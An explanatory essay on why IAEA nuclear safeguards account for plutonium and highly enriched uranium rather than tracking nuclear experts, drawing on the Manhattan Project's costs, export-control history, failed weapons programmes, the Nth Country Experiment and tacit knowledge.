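# Why IAEA safeguards track fissile material rather than nuclear scientists

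## What do IAEA safeguards count?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, checks whether countries keep their civil nuclear programmes peaceful. These checks are called safeguards. Kristine Madden, in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, defines them as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into weapons, and says they apply in 192 states.

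The definition covers material and leaves out people. More than 30 countries run power reactors, 417 in all according to the United Nations' *Atomic Energy*. All of these countries need reactor physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, and many countries without power reactors train them too. The IAEA itself runs fellowships and training courses in nuclear science. Part of what these specialists learn would be useful to a weapons programme. Yet IAEA inspectors keep no register of the world's nuclear specialists and do not follow them from job to job. They interview scientists in some investigations, but their routine work is to check how many kilograms of uranium and plutonium a country has, and where.

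### Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them

Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot do so by itself. Most power reactors need more uranium-235 than this, so enrichment plants raise its share, typically to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent is called low-enriched, and uranium at 20 per cent or above is called highly enriched. The IAEA (2025) uses this threshold in its reports on Iran. Weapons programmes have generally wanted uranium enriched to around 90 per cent. Some research and naval reactors also run on highly enriched uranium, so a country that has some is not necessarily building a bomb.

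Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in any reactor that burns uranium fuel, because some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. It leaves the reactor in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from everything else in the spent fuel. France, for example, does this on an industrial scale and puts the plutonium back into reactor fuel.

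IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, a legal category that covers uranium, plutonium and thorium (another heavy metal that can serve as a source of reactor fuel) in the forms listed in the agency's founding Statute. They do so because of concern about fissile material, a narrower category of material that can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. In practice, this means plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

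The same kinds of plant produce civil fuel and weapon material. An enrichment plant that supplies power stations uses the same machines a government would use to produce highly enriched uranium, and a reprocessing plant produces plutonium whatever its owner intends. Inspectors can therefore tell very little about a country's intentions from the existence of a plant. They learn more from what goes in, what comes out and whether the product stays where its owner reported it to be.

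### The treaty and the agency

The legal basis for most of this work is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty also encourages knowledge to spread. Article IV affirms every member's right to civil nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for that purpose.

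Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, before the treaty existed. It has 181 member states, a 35-seat Board of Governors and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN. The Board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot force its way into a building or seize material, and its inspectors enter a country on terms that country has agreed to. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes the safeguards department's mission as deterring proliferation "through the risk of early detection". Safeguards alert governments, which then decide how to respond.

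According to NTI, a non-profit group working on nuclear security, inspectors visiting a plant compare it with the design the state has submitted, collect samples and confirm the physical inventory of nuclear material. They install cameras over places such as spent fuel stores and put seals on equipment, so that tampering leaves a trace. Analysts in Vienna then check whether the results agree with the state's accounts.

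How much inspectors may see depends on the agreement, and there are three main layers.

- An item-specific agreement covers only the facilities, equipment and material that it names, and leaves the rest of a country's programme alone. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, have agreements of this type.
- A comprehensive safeguards agreement follows a model from 1971, INFCIRC/153, and puts all of a state's nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA counted 182 states with one in force in 2024.
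- An Additional Protocol follows a model from 1997, INFCIRC/540, and supplements an existing agreement with more information and access to more locations, because accounts of declared material cannot reveal material that a state has kept off the books. By the end of June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

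Safeguards are more limited in two groups of states. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA applies safeguards in selected civil facilities and the state may later withdraw material from them. States with very little nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures. The original protocol even suspended the state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify anything there. The IAEA considers this gap so serious that it no longer draws any conclusion about states that still have the original text.

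For other states, the agency issues a finding each year, and its scope depends on which agreements the state has in force. If a state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force and the agency has finished a wider evaluation, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material did so, which specialists call the broader conclusion. For 2025 it reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA issues no corresponding finding on whether a state's nuclear experts remained in peaceful activities.

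### The significant quantity

Since the agency counts kilograms, it needs some idea of how many kilograms matter. Its unit for this is the significant quantity. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device. The main values are these:

| Material | Significant quantity |
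|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent, including natural uranium) | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 |

For uranium, the figures refer only to the uranium-235, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. At 4 per cent, a common level for reactor fuel, nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235. For natural uranium, the equivalent is about 10 tonnes. The threshold is higher for low-enriched uranium because it is what the agency calls indirect-use material, which a state would have to process further before using it in a weapon. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are direct-use materials, so their thresholds are lower.

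The significant quantity is an approximation for planning that includes an allowance for losses in processing. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, objects to the common description of it as the *minimum* needed for a weapon. A smaller missing quantity could still be dangerous. Some critics have argued for decades that the values are too high and that the IAEA should lower them, but the agency has kept them as the basis of its inspection goals.

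The IAEA combines this unit with a deadline. For highly enriched uranium, inspectors aim to be able to detect within a month the diversion of one significant quantity, meaning the removal of that much declared material from peaceful use. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify the country's stock of highly enriched uranium. On 30 July the IAEA wrote to Iran, citing the one-month goal, and said that verification of the declared stock was overdue. It was still overdue when the Board of Governors discussed the results for 2025 in June 2026. The agency had been unable to draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, and the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), recorded "grave concern" that this material included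 the highly enriched uranium.

Under the 1971 model agreement, the IAEA must concentrate on the stages of the nuclear industry that involve material from which a state could readily make weapons, and keep verification of other material to a minimum. To apply that rule, its analysts map the routes by which a given state could obtain weapon-usable material, whether by diverting declared stocks, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one, and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA classes a route of two years or less as near term, one of two to five years as medium term and anything longer as long term. It checks short routes, and those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing, more often and more intensively.

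This planning does take expertise into account. Specialists from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also helped specify the industrial infrastructure, equipment, knowledge and technology a state would need to build and run it. Analysts periodically reassess each state's technical capabilities in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. But they treat know-how as a property of the whole country and as one of several inputs to a time estimate, which then determines how often inspectors visit to measure material.

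### The size of the system

According to the IAEA, 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material were under safeguards at the end of 2023, in 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations. Most of this material is plutonium in spent fuel, which nobody could use in a weapon without reprocessing it first, so the total does not mean that material for more than 200,000 weapons is ready to use. The total grows as reactors discharge more fuel, and the IAEA reported increases in both material and facilities for 2024.

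The IAEA department that safeguards this stock is small. In 2023 it had 848 staff and a regular budget of €162 million, plus €28 million in voluntary contributions. The regular budget came to a little under €700 for each significant quantity. According to another IAEA publication, the core inspectorate has just over 275 people. Inspectors and their colleagues spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or between four and five days for each verification.

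Figures for 2025, which Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) took from a video at the agency's symposium in November 2026, allow a rough comparison:

| Activity | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
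| Seals verified | about 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

Fieldwork was flat or slightly down over the two years, while purchases of satellite images rose by more than half. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, and the loss of access in Iran may account for part of the dip. Still, the figures are consistent with the agency's own account. IAEA planners describe a growing workload and strained budgets, and they want to compensate with more remote monitoring, automation and satellite data. The regular budget pays for inspections, but new equipment and methods depend increasingly on voluntary contributions from member states.

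## Why is fissile material hard to obtain?

The IAEA's small inspectorate can keep watch on the world's nuclear material partly because the dangerous kinds come from few places. Uranium itself is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and mines produce more than 50,000 tonnes of it a year. A significant quantity is roughly 10 tonnes of natural uranium, so annual production amounts to some 5,000 significant quantities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls uranium relatively rare, which is fair by comparison with iron, but a shortage of ore has not usually held weapons programmes back. Safeguards practice reflects this, since a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement does not have to list its uranium mines and mills among the facilities it declares (Baker 2023).

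The scarce materials are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than one per cent, so an enrichment plant has to repeat the same slight separation many times. Plutonium is easier to separate from uranium because it is a different element, but operators first need a reactor to produce it and then have to handle the spent fuel by remote control behind heavy shielding. Either route requires an industrial plant, specialised equipment and usually years of work before a government has any weapon-usable material.

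### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War, gives an idea of the proportions, because it built a whole industry from nothing and left detailed accounts. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost (million dollars of the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
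| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the weapons | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | Work outside the main sites | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A reserve option for the reactors | 27 | 1% |

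Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the fissile material, accounted for 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, the laboratory that most people associate with the bomb, cost less than a twentieth as much as those two sites. Of the roughly 130,000 people on the project, a few thousand at most worked there. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, deplored his colleagues' habit of taking the credit. He told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*).

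Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, also separates plant costs from operating costs. Plant costs, which probably cover construction and other one-off expenses, made up 73 per cent of the total, and 89 per cent at K-25, the most expensive enrichment plant. The United States therefore spent most of the money before it had enough material for a weapon, and each further bomb cost far less than the first once the factories were built.

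These shares need careful interpretation. The Americans built three kinds of enrichment plant at once during the war because nobody knew which would work best, and later methods have been much cheaper. Spending is also a poor measure of skill. A good deal of the knowledge that the project found hardest to gain was in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and much of it went into Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the accounts record it as factory costs. The figures do show that design was a small part of the expense and that production needed an industry.

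### Four properties of the material

Scarcity is one of four properties that make fissile material convenient to verify. People often confuse these properties with one another.

Every nuclear weapon, whatever its design, needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so an inspectorate that could account for all of both would cover every route to a weapon. In 1946, American officials based a plan for international control on much the same point about uranium. But having the material is not enough to make a working weapon. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) recalls that by the 1990s US intelligence agencies credited North Korea with one or two weapons, largely because of its plutonium, but that the country's first test, in 2006, more or less fizzled.

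Few can make it. Only about a dozen countries run enrichment plants, far fewer than run power reactors.

Fissile material is measurable. Inspectors can weigh it, and they can identify it with a detector because each of its isotopes emits radiation at characteristic energies. This lets them tell plutonium from lead. From a small sample, a laboratory can determine how enriched a batch of uranium is. Inspectors from rival countries can measure the same container and agree on the result.

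Nobody can copy fissile material, so a government that has 50 kilograms and gives away half has 25 left. A breeder reactor comes closest to copying it by producing more plutonium than it consumes, but this takes years and a large plant. By contrast, a government that shares a weapon design keeps the original, and the recipient can pass on any number of copies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments might verify rules on AI hardware, draws a similar contrast between fissile material and a trained AI model, whose stored parameters people can duplicate without any such physical limit.

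Something can be scarce without being measurable, indispensable or hard to copy. Experienced weapon designers are probably scarcer than plutonium, but no instrument can show how much they know or whether they have taught it to somebody else. Special steels and other parts for some enrichment machines have at times been scarce, but a weapons programme can do without them by using plutonium instead. A secret formula may be known to very few people, but once it leaks, others can copy it freely.

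Because fissile material is hard to produce, inspectors have a small number of places to watch and some time in which to watch them. If any machine shop could make highly enriched uranium in an afternoon, inspectors could still weigh and analyse whatever they found, but they would have to monitor every machine shop. Baker gives two reasons for the IAEA's focus on material: acquiring it is the hardest step towards a weapon, and its radiation makes it unusually easy to track.

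### Scarcity by agreement

Fissile material is scarce for governments that do not already have the plants to produce it, and it stays scarce partly because governments with such plants restrict what they sell. For some governments, it has not been scarce since the 1950s. Schaper (1998), in *The Case for Universal Full-Scope Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, estimated that the five nuclear-weapon states held about 228 tonnes of plutonium, or 28,500 significant quantities, and 1,722 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Only 2 tonnes of the plutonium and 10 tonnes of the uranium, all American, were under safeguards.

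The restriction starts with Article III of the NPT, which requires safeguards and also forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the resulting material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not list the equipment this covers, so in 1971 a group of supplier governments began meeting under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to decide. The Zangger Committee published its list in 1974. Specialists call it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

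In the same year, India tested a nuclear explosive developed with technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, then outside the NPT. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) reproduces the rules adopted by 15 governments from both sides of the Cold War. Under these rules, suppliers should sell items on the trigger list only if the buyer formally promises not to make any nuclear explosive, protects the items physically and accepts IAEA safeguards on them.

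The guidelines are stricter for enrichment and reprocessing plants. Suppliers should "exercise restraint" in selling them at all, and should encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones. A buyer of enrichment technology should agree not to enrich above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. If the buyer builds another plant of the same type within an agreed period, safeguards should apply to that plant too, even if the buyer made every part at home. This last rule amounts to an attempt to control knowledge, since it covers later use of a design the country learned from the first plant, but it does so by safeguarding plants rather than tracking engineers.

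The letters that came with the guidelines show how loose the agreement was. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany wanted suppliers to insist on safeguards over all of a buyer's nuclear activities, which the guidelines did not require. Japan, Switzerland and Belgium wrote that they did not yet have the laws to fully carry out the rules on technology transfer. Italy reserved its rights to civil nuclear technology under Article IV. Schaper records that suppliers later made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of sale.

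The most favourable assessment of what these controls have achieved comes from the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. Gheorghe argues that suppliers of nuclear technology compete for market share, so a buyer with several to choose from can play them off against one another and obtain sensitive plants on easy terms. The great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, but only when their own rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate. The theory therefore predicts many new nuclear-weapon states in the early Cold War and few afterwards. Gheorghe counts seven between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, when another state gave up its weapons. According to the publisher's description, Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, contrasts China, India and Israel, which benefited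 from the early competition, with Brazil and Iraq, which entered the market late and faced suppliers acting together.

The counts fit the theory, but there are only ten cases, and much else changed over the same decades. If the theory is right, the cartel should be harder to maintain in a world with several competing great powers.

### Kemp's objection

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, thinks that supply controls matter much less than governments assume. His argument rests on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that drives the slightly heavier uranium-238 in a gas towards its wall. An enrichment plant links many of these machines together. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, show that American officials were already worried in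 the 1960s that centrifuges would worsen the "Nth country" problem, their name for the prospect of an indefinite number of new nuclear powers. West German and Dutch engineers were developing the machine commercially, and their research was unclassified.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the technical side of this worry has come true because the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Part of the evidence comes from Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries. Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarises the result in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writing that 13 of the 20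 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 succeeded with a minimum of people and technical resources. Previously secret studies by the American and British governments had pointed to the same conclusion.

The technology required for a first weapon has not changed since the middle of the last century, while ordinary industry has kept improving, so a growing number of countries were bound to become technically capable of making one. Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect from outside, unlike K-25, which occupied an enormous building and used a great deal of electricity.

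Kemp would keep export controls. According to Jenkins, Kemp's article accepts that they delay a government by forcing it to develop its own machines and find its own mistakes, and that they keep high-performance centrifuges out of most hands. Nextgov adds that Kemp still considers them useful against routes that do not involve centrifuges. But Kemp argues that if denying equipment can only delay a government, policy should concentrate on why governments want nuclear weapons. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but built no bombs, which Kemp attributes more to security, alliances and international norms than to any shortage of equipment.

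If Kemp is right, fissile material is still indispensable, measurable and impossible to copy, and the accounts of declared material are as reliable as before. But it is less safe to assume that inspectors already know every possible source of the material. A country able to build a centrifuge plant unaided could build a second one in secret, and the uranium from that plant would not appear in the safeguards accounts.

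### Programmes that were slow or failed

Governments that tried to build a bomb have found it harder than this suggests. Hymans compares all the projects in which a country's leaders had clearly committed to building one. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. If technology were the main obstacle and had been getting easier, the later projects should have been quicker.

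Libya is the extreme case of a state failing to make fissile material. It bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who ran a black market in centrifuge technology, but could not make it work. After Libya abandoned the project in 2003, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Iraq got further, but after ten years and a billion dollars it had produced no weapons-grade uranium. According to Hymans, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had taken over the programme, asked the head of the centrifuge team in 1987 how long the first machine would take. The team leader thought it would take two years but said one for fear of giving offence. He was given 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run.

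A second reply, made in the conference presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, is that the countries that caused most concern, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges by themselves and turned to illicit or questionable purchases abroad. An earlier Physics Today article that Kemp co-wrote, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, gives a similar account of two of them. Khan copied designs while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took them home to Pakistan. Iraq's centrifuge programme floundered until disaffected German engineers helped it. This is real evidence that controls can work, since a supplier's refusal can set back a buyer who depends on him. It is weaker evidence against Kemp's main claim, because a government that bought a design when one was for sale might have managed without it.

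Export controls do not explain the failures either. According to Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), controls and inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and the slowdown was well under way by then. Lack of money does not explain the failures, because the countries that failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans blames management. Nuclear projects need many specialists who can make decisions on technical grounds, and rulers who govern through fear and favour tend to destroy the conditions for that. China looks like an exception, because it was a poor dictatorship that tested a bomb within nine years, but the general in charge protected the experts from politics.

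The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reaches a related conclusion about Iraq and Libya. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam weakened the institutions his weapons programme needed by fragmenting the Iraqi state, and Muammar Gaddafi did the same by dismantling the Libyan one. At a 2017 seminar held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Braut-Hegghammer suggested that Iraq might have succeeded during the 1990s had Saddam not invaded Kuwait, whereas Hymans thinks the project had already crumbled from within. Nobody can settle this disagreement, but it matters for the argument because Iraq is the case in which failure could most plausibly have been only a delay.

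Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their headline claims suggest, because they study different sets of countries. Kemp looks at every country that built centrifuges, many of which were orderly industrial states with no pressing wish for a bomb. Hymans looks at countries that badly wanted one, and since 1970 many of those have been dictatorships with weak institutions. Kemp concedes that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for internal reasons. Their findings together suggest that fissile material has stayed scarce partly because the governments most able to make it have seldom been the ones most eager to have it. This is more a lucky coincidence than a barrier, since a capable government could later decide that it wants the material.

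Iran shows that a patient country can eventually produce fissile material. Hymans wrote in 2012 that Iran had needed 25 years just to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and doubted that a bomb was near. Two years later, according to Jenkins, it had 19,000 centrifuges, and by 2025 it had a stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors have since been unable to verify. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* expects more countries to move towards weapons as the technical barriers weaken and the debate about the value of a deterrent intensifies. It therefore seems safest to treat the scarcity of fissile material as real, but as a result of expense, organisation and political choice as much as physics. That scarcity delays weapons programmes by an amount that depends on the country.

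### Chemical and biological weapons as a test

If international inspection depended on scarce ingredients, weapons made from common ones would have no inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI, groups fissile material with chemical precursors and biological agents as critical ingredients that states have tried to restrict. The treaties covering these three differ greatly.

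Chemical weapons precursors are often ordinary industrial chemicals that are also used in pesticides, plastics or ink. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare plants that make or handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats these inspections as an important precedent for verifying AI hardware. Verification therefore doesn't require a substance to be scarce. It seems to be enough that inspectors can identify it and that making militarily useful amounts takes a plant they can visit.

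A laboratory can grow a large stock of a biological agent from a small sample, so accounting for every gram would prove very little. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no accountancy and no verification body, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes it as notoriously violated. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, ran a vast secret programme for years afterwards. This record is what one would expect if counting fails for materials that can be copied.

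The comparison cannot prove this, because the treaties differ in more than the ingredients of the weapons they ban. Governments agreed on the biological convention in 1972, when the Soviet Union was still resisting inspectors on its soil, and on the chemical one after the Cold War had ended. Negotiators later drafted a verification protocol for biological weapons, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets and its own defensive research. There are also few other cases to compare. Outside nuclear arms control, Baker finds only two major agreements since 1945 with verification requirements, the chemical convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Verifying the European treaty meant counting tanks and aircraft, which are neither scarce nor hard for an industrial country to make.

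## How far does nuclear expertise go without fissile material?

Governments restrict fissile material, but for most of the nuclear age they have shared nuclear expertise freely. At first they guarded both. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped officials from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy for electricity, medicine and farming. His speech gave the policy its name, Atoms for Peace.

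### Atoms for Peace

Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow the sharing of nuclear knowledge with other countries. The following year Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened an international school of nuclear science, and Oak Ridge took foreign students too. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear sites over the next two decades. Munir Ahmad Khan, who led Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission from 1972, had studied at Argonne.

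In August 1955 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, presided. Participants submitted more than a thousand papers, many on previously secret subjects, including the chemistry of reprocessing.

The IAEA grew out of the same initiative, and its founders gave it two jobs, to promote nuclear energy and to ensure that its help served no military purpose. *An Overview of the Evolution, Operation and Status of Nuclear Safeguards* (Persbo, Mayo and Peterson, 2005) calls these objectives contradictory, because spreading civil nuclear energy also spreads the fundamentals of weapons technology. The agency's technical cooperation programme trains nuclear specialists, while another part of the agency counts uranium and plutonium. The programme pays for fellowships, courses, visiting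 experts and equipment. Most of its projects concern health, agriculture and safety, but some have dealt with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium mining to reprocessing.

In a 1957 report quoted by Miller (2017) in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the US National Security Council argued that American leadership in civil nuclear technology would help win acceptance for safeguards. Recipients would get reactors, fuel and training, and in return would let inspectors check the material. Suppliers also had more self-interested reasons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements and found very little sign that concern about proliferation determined who received help.

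Far more countries now have nuclear training than nuclear weapons. More than 30 countries run power reactors, and more than 50, including Jamaica, Ghana and Peru, have research reactors, which are used to produce isotopes and train students. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Miller lists 28 states that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued a weapon between 1945 and 2009, including Japan, Canada, West Germany and Finland.

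This gap is weak evidence of what expertise can achieve, because most of those governments did not want a bomb. American officials ran a better test in the 1960s, when they asked capable people to design one to see how far they would get.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, managers at the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, recruited young physicists to try to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. They wanted "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", according to the declassified record quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after a problem that already worried American officials. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from two heavily redacted reports that the National Security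 Archive has published.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, one that a small country could build in small numbers to gain influence in foreign affairs. They could use open literature and unclassified computing help, but nothing secret. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have given them a hint.

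The managers had expected this to take a year, but it took almost three, with the physicists working part-time. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966. After a hypothetical test in April 1967, they spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and others. Nobody told them whether the design would work until after their final briefing, at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran weapon designer who edited the project's report, then said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

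The result shows that secrecy about design was a weak barrier even in the 1960s, but the usual summary, that three students designed an atomic bomb, makes it sound more alarming than it was. The physicists were ignorant of weapons, and Nautilus describes them as chosen for that reason, but Livermore hired selectively, and the three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with a physics doctorate. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not, and they could read two decades of published research. Nobody built the device, so the experiment tested neither manufacture nor the management of a real programme. Two Livermore critics added that the physicists made one basic choice partly because the problem appealed to them, whereas a real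 government might have cared more about speed.

Because of the redactions, an outsider cannot judge how hard the sources were to find, or whether the physicists learned anything that a foreign team could not have. Energy Department reviewers removed the bibliography, the discussion of open sources, the conclusions about whether the design was practicable and nearly all the technical detail. They also removed the substance of a section listing possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. The Archive has appealed against some of the cuts.

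The reviewers did leave in some cost estimates. C. R. Henry, who wrote that appendix, identified plutonium production as the weapon's major expense. A typical estimate was $60 million for the necessary plants and another $10 million a year to run them, with a staff of several hundred. In the project's scenario, the country's treasury ruled that it could afford only one of the two fissile materials. The physicists had shown that a very small team could produce a design, but they assumed that a much larger organisation would supply the plutonium.

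### Skill that nobody can write down

Frank remarked in the briefings that many people after the war had believed an atomic secret could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. Frank thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), later developed this argument in full. It drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that making a weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi defined the opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and transfer impersonally (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build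 the bomb*).

In an article for The Independent, the two sociologists illustrate the point with the Manhattan Project. Its physicists at first expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part and turning it into a bomb to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

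If making nuclear weapons depends on people's skills, those skills can be lost when the people die. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the craft. Later writers on disarmament have taken up the idea, including Ritchie (2023), who in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

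The delay this obstacle causes is hard to measure because most programmes were struggling to produce material at the same time. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until 1949. Soviet engineers may have needed some of those four years to learn how to build the bomb from the description, but they also had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium. That work would have delayed the test however well they understood the design.

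The effects are easier to separate in two other countries. By 1977 South Africa had prepared a device and a test site in the Kalahari desert, but its enrichment plant had not yet produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Sweden never got that far, although its defence researchers studied weapons for years and it had set up its civil nuclear programme in the late 1940s partly as the basis for a military one. According to Miller, the plan ran into trouble over plutonium because the reactors used heavy water from the United States, which objected to any military use, and a reprocessing plant would have made no commercial sense before 1975. By 1963 the civil engineers had concluded that reactors fuelled with American enriched uranium would be cheaper, but the American fuel came with inspections. Other considerations also turned Sweden against the bomb, but its experts could not get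 around the lack of a plutonium supply.

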